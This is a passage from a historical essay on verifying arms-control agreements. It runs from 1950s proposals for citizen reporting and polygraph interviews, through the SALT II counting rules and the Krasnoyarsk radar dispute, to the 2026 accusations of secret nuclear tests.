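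These plans existed only on paper, and no inspectors tested them. But the planners were amateurs with little time, and Melman assumed that military professionals had already thought of more. Either way, the plans pose a problem for his labour estimate. Needing 40,000 man-years of work would make it hard to build a secret force under an agreement, but not if the workers had done the job openly the year before.

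### Whether weak indicators add up

Melman accepted that each method had gaps but argued that the gaps were in different places, so several methods together would be much stronger than any one. An evader would have to succeed at many points at once, while inspectors needed to succeed at only a few. Bruno Boley, who wrote the paper on airframes, expected proof to come from "the weight of accumulated discoveries".

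The argument is sound if the indicators are independent. Suppose each of five weak indicators appears in 60% of cheating states and 40% of honest ones. If all five appear, an initial 10% estimate of the probability of cheating rises to 46%. But a country with a civilian space programme would also buy special alloys, precision gyroscopes and rocket pumps, and hire engineers to work with them. If a single rocket programme, whether civilian or military, produces all five indicators, they count as one, and the estimate rises only to 14%.

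These methods also do little to find weapons made before the agreement, even when combined. Factory inspection, budget audits and checks on current employment are all ways of detecting work in progress, and aerial photographs are poor at revealing missiles that are already hidden.

Combining indicators works better when inspectors can use one to decide where to look next. An odd building in a photograph or a strange budget item might mean nothing by itself, but it would justify a visit. Melman called the ability to follow up suspicious evidence essential to any method of inspection, so he wanted inspectors to have unrestricted access to places and people. His estimates for the United States alone total 15,000 to 31,000 field staff, not counting administrators, whereas the Allied military commission in Germany had about 1,000 officers and men.

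The study supports indirect verification less than it first appears to, because its indicators would guide direct inspection. If a state refused to admit inspectors, they could not resolve their suspicions. Admitting them would also expose secrets. Melman played down the risk to commercial secrets, arguing that a firm's lead came more from its ability to do new research than from particular secrets. That may be true of manufacturers, but the argument doesn't cover permitted weapons that would lose their value if a rival learned how they worked.

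The study omits military plans, the most direct evidence of intent. Melman explained in a footnote that he was concerned with production and wanted methods that relied as little as possible on the records and statements of groups like the military. He found it hard to imagine a serious evasion that did not involve professional officers, willingly or not, so the people handing over the plans would probably be taking part in it.

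That is a good reason not to believe a general who produces a harmless plan, but a weaker reason not to look for a genuine one. Melman also applied the rule inconsistently, because budgets too are records kept by the government under suspicion. The closest he came to an indicator of intent was another footnote, on a suggestion that an international agency follow political debate in each country for signs that opinion was turning in favour of evasion. For information about the plot itself, he looked to the workforce, through a scheme he called "inspection by the people", in which ordinary citizens would have a duty to report violations.

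## Proposals to question people instead of searching places, 1958–1964

A government that hides a missile factory and disguises its budget must still tell some people what to make. Those people know things that photographs can't show, and they still know them after the factory has closed. Inspectors who could obtain that knowledge might learn about old stockpiles and future plans, where physical inspection was weakest. Between 1956 and 1964 several American researchers worked out ways to obtain it. Melman wanted ordinary citizens to come forward. Lewis Bohn, of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, also wanted to identify and question the people most likely to know.

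### A legal duty to report

Under Melman's scheme, the disarmament agreement would oblige every citizen to report violations to the international inspectorate. The inspectors would get radio time and newspaper space to explain the agreement and describe what to look for, such as parts machined to the tolerances of a missile gyroscope, or a university workshop turning out components. People would send their reports by post, and inspectors would keep mailing themselves test letters from across the country to check that the government wasn't stopping the mail. Anyone who reported a violation would automatically come under the inspectorate's protection, which might include help to move abroad.

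*Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy 1971), a law journal article, collected several more elaborate proposals. The physicist Leo Szilard imagined offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. Bohn suggested telephone offices that would take anonymous calls, so a wiretap would not identify the caller. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung wanted every household to have a small radio transmitter tuned to the inspectorate. Portnoy thought all of these intruded on governments more than necessary and preferred communication by mail.

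The test letters would expose a government that stopped all mail to the inspectors. They would be much less useful against one that watched only the letters of people working on its secret programme, which are the letters the inspectors most need.

### What people in six countries said they would do

The scheme fails if nobody is willing to report. In March 1958 William Evan, a Columbia sociologist, had the Gallup organisation and other pollsters ask people in six countries three questions. Would they favour a worldwide inspection organisation to make sure that no nation made nuclear weapons or missiles? Should it be each person's duty to report secret attempts to make them? And if they knew that someone in their own country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would they report it? Melman's book gives these results:

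| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |

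In the United States, support rose from the first question to the last. Evan had expected it to fall, because the later questions asked more of people. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those who would report a violation tended to say that people should obey the law. Evan also tried the questions on 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation he had picked for its patriotism. Only 53% favoured inspection, but 59% said they would report a violation. He concluded that many people were probably expressing a general belief in peace or in doing one's legal duty, rather than a loyalty to mankind above the nation.

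Among scientists and engineers, who would be the most likely to recognise a secret weapons programme, 84% said they would report one, compared with 69% of everyone else. But only 51 scientists and engineers were interviewed across all six countries, so the 84% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The Japanese and Indian samples were also unrepresentative. College graduates made up 43% of the Japanese sample, and only about a quarter of the Indians interviewed were women.

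A bigger problem is the wording of Evan's question. As Portnoy pointed out, it isn't clear how many people took "someone" to include their own government. It is easier to promise to report a gang of fanatics with a bomb in a cellar than to promise to report the defence ministry when it says the weapons are essential and a neighbour's job depends on them. Evan did not ask specifically about reporting the government, or about how strongly people held their opinions. He accepted that answers to a new and hypothetical question might not predict behaviour, though he thought an actual law would make people more willing to report.

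Melman argued that even if only half of those who said yes acted on it, the inspectors would still have massive support. But the number could have fallen by a factor of a hundred instead of by half. Nobody had comparable figures for the Soviet Union, the country Americans most wanted to check. Melman doubted that a poll there would have meant much, since people who fear reprisals don't give strangers their honest opinion of the government. A Norwegian survey in 1964 found large majorities in favour, but this too was evidence about a country whose compliance was not a concern.

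### Choosing whom to ask

Bohn first suggested questioning people in January 1956, in a RAND memorandum written a year before Melman's study began. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) presents the idea as a supplement to physical inspection that could apply to many kinds of arms-control agreement, because inspectors would look for people at various levels who knew of a violation and would not have to find the violation itself. Bohn later called this approach "knowledge detection".

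*An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964) describes how inspectors might check compliance with an arms-control agreement by questioning people. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon, issued the study as a secret report in 1962 and released most of it two years later. The parties to the agreement would identify scientists, officers and political figures who, because of their positions, would probably know about new weapons, nuclear tests or troop movements. Inspectors would regularly question some of them, probably chosen at random, while a polygraph recorded their breathing, blood pressure and sweating. If several people's answers pointed to the same violation, the inspectors would ask to visit the site. They could therefore make fewer visits without losing confidence in the agreement.

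The physicist Bernard Feld reviewed the options in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American academic journal *Daedalus*. He thought long psychological interviews, drugs and hypnosis deserved study as well as the polygraph, mainly because so little was known about them, but he warned that constitutions and standards of civilised conduct limited their use. Orlansky was unimpressed by drugs, which could make people talkative but also suggestible and confused, and thought it extremely doubtful that anyone who resisted could be hypnotised.

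Feld also suggested a census of specialists, much like Melman's checks on registers of technical personnel. It could miss students who went straight from university into a secret laboratory, since no colleague would notice the absence of somebody who had never published. The census would therefore need complete records of advanced students as well as working scientists.

Questioning can protect secrets better than a site visit. Polygraph examiners normally ask yes-or-no questions and review them with the subject beforehand. A weapons designer who answers "no" to "Do you know of any undeclared missiles?" reveals much less than an inspector would learn by walking through his workshop. If the polygraph could reliably show whether the answer was true, questioning would come close to a non-intrusive test. It might even work for plans, which leave few physical traces.

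Bohn (1963), in *Whose Nuclear Test*, applied non-physical inspection to a nuclear test ban. At the time, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many site visits a ban on underground explosions would need. Questioning was attractive because, as Orlansky noted, people might know about a test too small or remote for instruments to detect.

A refusal to answer would be difficult to interpret. An honest government might refuse to let foreigners question its best weapons designers because they also know secrets the agreement allows it to keep, and an honest designer might find the procedure humiliating. Suppose 90% of cheating governments and 50% of honest ones would refuse. A refusal would then raise the estimated probability of cheating from 10% to only about 17%. If the agreement gave inspectors a clear right to the interview, a refusal would itself be a violation, but it still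 wouldn't show that the government was hiding weapons.

### How well the lie detector worked

Orlansky tried to find out how accurate the polygraph was and found that the people who used it didn't know. American military and security agencies had carried out about 200,000 examinations in ten years without summarising the results. He made nine visits to five government organisations to look for data. Examiners told him that independent evidence had confirmed 95% to 97% of their judgements, but none offered records to support this.

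The US Army's military police reported 4,622 examinations, in which examiners judged 1,302 people deceptive. About half of these people confessed during the examination, and further investigation confirmed the verdict on another fifth. Nobody found evidence to support the verdict on the remaining 27.5%. Confessions are also imperfect evidence of the test's accuracy, because an examiner often knows a good deal about the case before he looks at the chart, and a suspect may confess because he believes that the machine works.

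Examiners in laboratory studies had less outside information, and their judgements were right in roughly 70% to 100% of cases, with a median of about 92%. But lying about a pretend theft is less frightening than lying about a real one, and most subjects were not trying to beat the test.

People who tried to beat a lie detector often succeeded. Joseph Kubis, of Fordham University, asked 20 people to conceal a number they had picked from a set of cards. Examiners normally identified the number 75% to 80% of the time. When the subjects secretly tensed their muscles at certain questions, the rate fell to between 10% and 20%, and thinking of something exciting worked almost as well. By consistently using these tricks on a decoy number, subjects could get the examiner to choose it more than half the time. These results were preliminary and came from a small group given simple instructions. A government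 planning to cheat could give its scientists months of practice, and Orlansky judged Soviet expertise in the field to be at least equal to American expertise.

He concluded that the polygraph could provide a basis for detecting deception, but that nobody knew how much it added to a good interview. He recommended a research programme, including work on countermeasures, and professional standards for examiners. If the polygraph was being considered for arms control, he also wanted research on how culture and politics affected the results, since an official who lies to foreigners for his country's sake may feel no guilt.

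Orlansky also argued, more hopefully, that inspectors looking for leads need only a pattern across many people, whereas convicting one person of a crime requires very high accuracy. As a hypothetical example, inspectors question 1,000 officials with a polygraph that marks 10% of truthful people and 90% of liars as deceptive. If all the officials are truthful, about 100 fail. If 50 are hiding a violation, about 140 fail, including 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

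Suppose inspectors question 1,000 officials using a test that 10% of truthful people and 90% of liars fail. An honest country would produce about 100 failures, and a country with 50 liars among those officials would produce about 140. To interpret the result, the inspectors have to know in advance how often truthful officials of that country fail when foreigners question them about state secrets. If the true rate is 14%, an honest country also produces about 140 failures. If the rate is 10% but the 50 liars have trained until only 20% of them fail, the cheating country produces about 105, which is hard to distinguish from 100.

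The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence on polygraph tests in 2003. It found that tests about a specific incident did much better than chance but were far from perfect, at least with people untrained in countermeasures. Screening large groups was much harder. In the council's example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If examiners set the threshold high enough that only about 40 people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. In 2019, the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the later research and concluded that the council's verdict still held.

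### How many people can keep a secret

Without a reliable lie detector, inspectors depend on somebody choosing to tell them. If n people know about a violation, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n informed people independently has a probability p of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, hundreds of times lower than the figures in Evan's polls, that chance is about 5% with 50 informed people, 63% with 1,000, and 95% with about 3,000.

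The best argument for Melman's scheme is that a big secret programme risks exposure even if almost everybody in it is loyal. The risk also grows with time. If each person has a 0.1% chance of reporting in any one year, a programme of 50 people has a 39% chance of being exposed within ten years. Small conspiracies are much less likely to be exposed. For a six-person weapons system of the kind that one of Melman's evasion teams described, the chance of a report is only 0.6% a year.

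Compartmentation reduces n, the number of workers who understand what they are making. A report would be practically certain if all 20,000 or more workers on Melman's missile force understood, but if only one in a hundred did, n would be 200 and the chance of a report would drop to 18%. Teaching the public to recognize suspicious work might raise n again, but only among people making parts with no civilian use.

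Fear lowers p, the chance that any one person will report a violation. Recruitment lowers it too, because a government will choose people it trusts for secret work. If p falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people will report falls from 63% to under 10%. Polls of the general public don't measure p for people chosen this way, even if everyone answers honestly.

Shared loyalty is a more serious problem because it means that people's decisions to report are not independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the whole workforce regards the programme as a patriotic duty and nobody will report it, and a 10% chance that opinion is divided and each person has a 1% chance of reporting. The average p is still 0.1%, but the chance of a report from 1,000 people falls from 63% to 10%, and it stays at 10% however many more people learn the secret. The Haganah seems to have been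 closer to the case of shared loyalty, and Weimar Germany to that of divided opinion.

### Retaliation, false reports and closed societies

Critics doubted that people would risk reporting violations. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had severe penalties for revealing security information, and even if they repealed those laws, an informant could lose his job and his friends. Supporters replied that a government caught punishing informants would expose its own violation, and that inspectors could make spot checks. Portnoy partly agreed, but could not see how an inspectorate would deliver rewards or safe passage under a hostile government. Such a government could also get around the spot checks by dismissing an informant on a pretext such as lateness.

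Orlansky noted that American law did not allow anyone to force a person to take a polygraph test, and that a test was unlikely to work on somebody who wouldn't cooperate. An agreement obliging a government to produce its scientists for interview would not ensure that they were useful witnesses. A government could also keep its best-known scientists ignorant of the programme, so that they could truthfully deny knowing about it.

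False reports would be a serious practical problem. In a country of 100 million adults, if one person in 100,000 sent a mistaken or malicious report each year, the inspectorate would receive 1,000 of them, whether or not the government was cheating. The government could also send false reports itself to bury a true one. Portnoy pointed to the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 complaints from individuals by 1970. It had rejected about 95% of them without asking the accused government to comment, and fewer than 20 cases had gone to a higher body.

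For arms control, he proposed sending reports about one country to its rival, which would compare them with satellite pictures and other intelligence. If a report still looked serious, the rival would put it to the accused government and ask for an explanation and perhaps a site visit. This would probably weed out many false reports. But it would also reveal to the rival any legitimate military secrets in the reports, and if the accused government saw the details of a true report, it might well work out who had written it.

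Everyone found the Soviet Union the hardest case. Melman conceded that if conditions there did not change, inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on their own monitoring. Others were more optimistic. Some argued that an autocracy would produce more informants than a democracy because more people resented it, and Portnoy mentioned the Soviet tradition of citizens helping to enforce the law. He also suggested letting governments veto what the inspectorate told their citizens, as long as citizens could still write to the inspectorate. But a government with that veto could keep its citizens from learning to recognise a violation.

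In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would agree to have whole populations act as an inspection force. Khrushchev said he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time". Saying so did not commit him to anything, and Portnoy thought the only way to find out whether he meant it would have been to propose it. Even if he had signed, the agreement would have been unequal, because Americans could have reported their government's violations at far less risk than Soviet citizens could have reported theirs.

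### What treaties adopted

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the argument over test inspections by leaving underground tests out of their ban. The treaty gives no one the right to visit sites or question people. By 1971, according to Portnoy, politicians and academics had almost completely ignored inspection by the people. He wanted to use it to verify a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, since a satellite can't see how many warheads are inside a missile. The United States and the Soviet Union did not take up the idea. No major arms-control treaty since then has required citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate, or officials to take a lie-detector test.

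Some agreements let inspectors interview staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, allows inspectors to question workers at a facility they are visiting, but the host government's representatives may be in the room and may object to questions they consider irrelevant. A worker who wanted to reveal a violation would have to do it in front of representatives of the government he was accusing.

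The UN Security Council went much further in November 2002, when it ordered Iraq to let inspectors privately interview anyone they chose and take witnesses and their families out of the country. This was close to what Szilard had wanted, but the Council imposed it on a government under threat of war.

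## Treaty limits drawn around what can be seen: missiles, radars and nuclear tests, 1972–2026

In their treaties of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles with several warheads without having to establish what was inside each missile. The treaties restricted things that satellites and radars could observe, chosen so that a country could hardly build the force its rival feared without revealing them.

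### Counting missiles by type

A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads releases them one after another towards different targets, and satellites can't count the warheads while the missile is in its silo. *SALT Two Joint Draft Text*, an American negotiating paper from November 1975, still listed this problem as unresolved.

*SALT II* (1979), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Vienna that June, used flight tests to determine which missiles counted as carrying several independently targetable warheads. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, even if the country had also tested it with one. A similar rule applied to launchers. Each side could have 1,200 launchers for these missiles, at most 820 of them on land. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments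 broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

Suppose a country has 300 missiles of one type, which it has tested with up to six warheads. It puts six warheads on 100 of them and one on each of the other 200. Only 100 missiles really have multiple warheads, but all 300 count against the ceiling of 820. Its rival can also work out the largest number of warheads the force could legally carry, because SALT II banned putting more warheads on an existing type than the country had already tested on it:

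- most the rival must allow for: 300 × 6 = 1,800 warheads
- actual number: (100 × 6) + (200 × 1) = 800 warheads

The rival overestimates by 1,000 warheads, but it only has to watch flight tests and count silos. As long as the other side puts no more warheads on each missile than it has tested, any error will be an overestimate, which a cautious government prefers.

The rule works against the country being counted. The Soviet Union had tested its SS-19 with both single and multiple warheads, so every SS-19 counted as a multiple-warhead missile. Around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, silos for older single-warhead missiles looked much like those for the SS-19, and Moscow agreed to count every silo in both areas as holding a multiple-warhead missile. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but never deployed it with more than three. Counting seven on each of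 its 550 missiles would have given 3,850 warheads, compared with 1,650 at three each. Washington promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three. The Soviet Union could use radar to check the promise about tests, but it could not confirm the promise about deployment from outside the silo.

An obvious way to cheat would be to put several warheads on a missile tested with only one. The military would then be relying on a release mechanism that had never flown, unless it had disguised the tests. SALT II therefore counted every manoeuvre a missile made to aim and release a warhead, even if no warhead was released. If an existing type of missile flew with a single warhead and a device for aiming it, that warhead had to make up at least half the weight the missile could throw, which left less room for others.

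### Keeping the tests visible

These limits depend on countries being able to observe each other. The treaties refer to a country's own satellites, radars and listening posts as its "national technical means of verification". SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of its book on verification, traces the phrase to the 1972 treaty on missile defences and finds that none of the agreements using it defines it. The Americans did not want to list their secret systems, and the Soviet side apparently did not want to legitimise American listening stations in countries near its borders.

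Both governments promised not to interfere with these systems or deliberately hide things from them. Moscow had once regarded satellite photography as spying, but dropped its objection in 1963 without explanation, probably because its own satellites had become useful. Washington helped by refusing until 1978 to admit that it was photographing the Soviet Union.

Telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test, caused more trouble. A rival can record these data, which help to establish how much weight the missile can throw and how accurate it is. SALT II limited the weight but not the accuracy, which any army would want to keep secret. The negotiators compromised by letting each side encode its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification, but they did not define what counted as impeding it.

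The Soviet Union had begun encoding in the mid-1970s, after its spies learned how much American satellites could pick up, and in January 1984 President Reagan accused it of breaking the rule. SIPRI faulted the compromise for trying to protect both verification and legitimate secrets. The 1991 START treaty largely removed the ambiguity by banning most encoding and requiring both sides to hand over recordings of their tests. This protected verification but exposed some legitimate secrets.

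Other rules required permitted equipment to look different from limited equipment. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft built on the airframe of a heavy bomber, and it agreed to alter them within six months so that observers could see they were unable to bomb. The visible difference had to concern what the aircraft could do, so repainting them would not have been enough. New silos for missiles with multiple warheads also had to look different from other silos.

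Satellites alone could not verify every treaty limit. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (text in Los Angeles Times, 1987) allowed each side to make a missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one. The Soviet SS-25 was such a missile. Because satellites could not reliably distinguish its stages from those of the banned SS-20, the United States stationed inspectors at the gates of the factory in Votkinsk.

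### The Backfire bomber

SALT II capped heavy bombers. It named the existing ones and added any future type that could do a heavy bomber's job about as well. The Soviet Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was hard to place. Moscow called it a medium-range aircraft for use against Europe, China and ships. Some Americans thought it was also meant for the United States, and the two camps argued over much the same facts:

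| Evidence | What it suggested | Why it didn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Range | US Air Force analysts thought it could reach the United States; the CIA's estimates were shorter | The answer changed with the assumed speed, height and bomb load |
| Bases | Mostly in the west and the far east of the country, suited to regional targets | Crews could move to Arctic airfields in a crisis |
| Refuelling equipment | Early aircraft had a probe for taking on fuel in flight | The Soviet Union took the probes off, and mechanics could put them back |
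| Crew exercises | Mostly attacks on ships and on targets around the Soviet borders | A crew could fly one way and land in a third country such as Cuba |

The bases and exercises were fairly good evidence of what the Soviet air force intended at the time. But the Americans wanted to know what it could do in a war, and a government could change its bases, probes and training much faster than it could build a new bomber.

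At Vienna, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement that his country would not give the Backfire the ability to operate at intercontinental distances, including by refuelling it in flight. He also promised not to raise production above the current rate, which he confirmed was 30 aircraft a year.

The statement didn't persuade the treaty's critics in the Senate, but it changed what some of the indicators meant. After it, a Backfire crew practising refuelling over the Arctic would have been strong evidence of a broken promise rather than a hint about Soviet plans. So would a thirty-first aircraft built in a year, if American analysts could count production that precisely. In 1991, when the two countries signed START, Moscow gave a similar assurance and added a ceiling of 300 Backfires in the air force and 200 in the navy.

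### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 treaty on missile defences took this idea further. Each government feared that the other would build a defence of its whole territory and then feel safe enough to strike first. Interceptor missiles are fairly small and quick to make, but the large radars needed to guide them take years to build and are impossible to hide. However, radars that only give early warning of an attack look much the same.

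The negotiators dealt with this by requiring any new early-warning radar to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. There it could still detect incoming missiles, but it was badly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior.

In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. If it was an early-warning radar, its position and direction broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States did not have to show that the Soviet Union planned a national missile defence.

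Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty exempted from the rule on location. The exemption made the radar's purpose an issue again, and the dispute lasted six years. The American case was still strong, because the radar closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere and was poorly oriented for tracking satellites. In 1987 Moscow let three US congressmen walk through the unfinished building. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar was a plain violation, and the government had it pulled down.

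Later accounts suggest that Soviet planners wanted to close a gap in their early-warning coverage and chose Krasnoyarsk because building in the far north would have cost more. If so, the United States was right that the radar violated the treaty, but those Americans who saw it as the start of a national missile defence were wrong about its purpose. States will sometimes break a ban on preparations without intending to take the next step.

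That is the tradeoff for not having to infer intent. The Backfire dispute showed how long people can argue about what a preparation means when it is only evidence of intent. When the preparation itself is banned, as the German General Staff was after 1919, the verifier only has to establish that it happened.

SALT II prohibited each side from keeping spare missiles at its launch sites or testing equipment for reloading silos quickly, since these would be preparations for firing a second round. The Soviet Union also agreed not to make the third stage of the SS-16 missile. That promise was weaker, because nobody can photograph a missile stage inside a factory. A ban of this kind is useful only if it covers something that outsiders can see, that the feared activity needs, and that the parties can do without in their permitted work.

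### Monitoring after New START

As relations improved, the two countries replaced the type rule with a more accurate count based on the number of warheads actually on each missile. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their shape. This was close to a non-intrusive test, though it required the host's cooperation. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each side could make up to 18 inspections a year.

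The pandemic stopped New START inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending its ban on interfering with the satellites that monitored compliance. Each country now depends largely on its own intelligence. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but many missiles on both sides have room for more warheads than they carry, and without inspections neither side can directly check whether the other has added any.

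The old type rule would have been less affected by the loss of inspectors, because it counted every missile as carrying the most warheads its type could carry. It would also have overstated the size of both arsenals.

Little has replaced New START. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein, two American arms-control specialists, mentioned reports of a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, and that the two were not talking. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*,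 2026).

On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept a limit because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

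### A limit too low to see

Unlike the missile treaties, which limit what can be observed, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, including those far too small for distant instruments to detect reliably.

Weapons laboratories are still allowed to do "subcritical" experiments, in which ordinary explosives crush a small amount of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. If the reaction sustains itself, even briefly, the experiment is "supercritical". Such an experiment releases nuclear energy and so breaks a zero-yield ban, according to a briefing from VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre. Both kinds of experiment can use the same tunnel, steel chamber and staff.

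The treaty's monitoring network will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. The stations detect tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The Washington Times (2026) puts the network's threshold for detecting a nuclear blast at 500 tons of explosive power. A supercritical experiment might release no more energy than 5 kilograms of TNT, 100,000 times less.

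Instruments can identify much smaller explosions in places that seismologists know well. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* cites a 2002 US National Academy of Sciences study that found experts could identify explosions of 1,000 tons anywhere, of about 100 tons in hard rock in many regions, and of 10 tons or less at Russia's test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. These figures assume that nobody tries to hide the blast. A country could muffle it by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling.

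One defence of the arrangement is that a test too small to detect is also too small to matter, which would make verification adequate. That is plausible for the smallest experiments, from which an experienced nuclear power would learn fairly little about a new design, but less plausible for a muffled test of several hundred tons.

### Novaya Zemlya

Because the instruments could not settle the matter, American officials turned to activity at the test sites, though an episode in 1997 had given them reason to be careful. In August of that year, satellite images showed what looked like test preparations on Novaya Zemlya. Seismometers then recorded a small tremor in the region, which some officials suspected was a nuclear explosion. Further analysis put the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site, and a panel convened by the CIA concluded that it was not a nuclear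 explosion. Russia was carrying out subcritical experiments at the site at the time, which would explain the activity there.

In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Asked whether Russia had carried out such tests, he answered that it had the capability. As in Field Test 34, evidence of what a site could do did not prove what was being done there. Two weeks later his agency said that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. The State Department has repeated the accusation in its yearly compliance reports, but the public versions give almost none of the evidence. Russia denies the accusation, and the test-ban organisation said in 2019 that its network had detected nothing unusual.

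The secret evidence may be better than the public evidence. An intercepted conversation or a source inside a laboratory could show what happened in a chamber even if no seismometer could detect it. But other governments can't assess evidence they haven't seen.

### Lop Nur

The United States has been more open about its case on China. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the State Department's August 2019 report said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but did not call this a violation. The June 2020 report, quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, listed reasons for concern at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang: China seemed to be preparing to use the site year-round, was digging extensively, and had explosive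 containment chambers. It had also often blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory.

The digging and the chambers are weak evidence, because permitted experiments need them too. The United States does subcritical experiments in tunnels where it once tested bombs. The missing data look more suspicious, because a country that complies has less reason to withhold them. But the test-ban organisation said in April 2020 that the data had flowed without interruption since the previous August, and states still take part in the network voluntarily.

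In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a U.S. State Department under secretary, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling. Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

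Ben Dando, of the Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR, agreed that the balance between different kinds of seismic wave was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, and he thought a natural event was still possible. The test-ban organisation said its station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently identify their cause from those data alone. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

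Satellite images did not settle the question either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no unusual activity at Lop Nur in its images and no conclusive evidence of an explosion, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*. This is weak evidence in China's favor, because preparations for one small test might not look unusual at a site where crews dig and build all year.

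### The dispute in late 2026

The treaty allows direct inspection of a suspected test site, but only once it is in force, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, 35 have done so. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an inspection in Namibia, with some playing the suspected state. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, described the exercise to Chernenko in the interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*.

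Inspectors might well find traces of a test with a yield of several hundred tons, but they would have much more trouble detecting one with a yield of a few kilograms inside a steel chamber. The best evidence would be in the chamber, along with weapon secrets that the host is entitled to protect. In 2023 Jill Hruby, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that countries might let each other place radiation detectors at their subcritical experiments. A detector outside the chamber might show whether a chain reaction had occurred without revealing the weapon's design. Neither Russia nor China is known to have accepted. In February 2026 the Star Tribune reported another proposal, to put seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site. These would help detect muffled tests but not the smallest experiments.

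The United States is trying to improve its instruments. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). A foreign analyst who saw only the digging and detected only the tremor might have drawn the wrong conclusion about this experiment too.

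None of this has settled the accusations. President Trump has said the United States will test "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, both of which deny testing. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to the international organisations in Vienna, urged the nuclear powers to keep to their moratoria and said Russia would respond proportionately to any test. An unproven inference from one weak tremor could therefore help start a round of actual nuclear tests.

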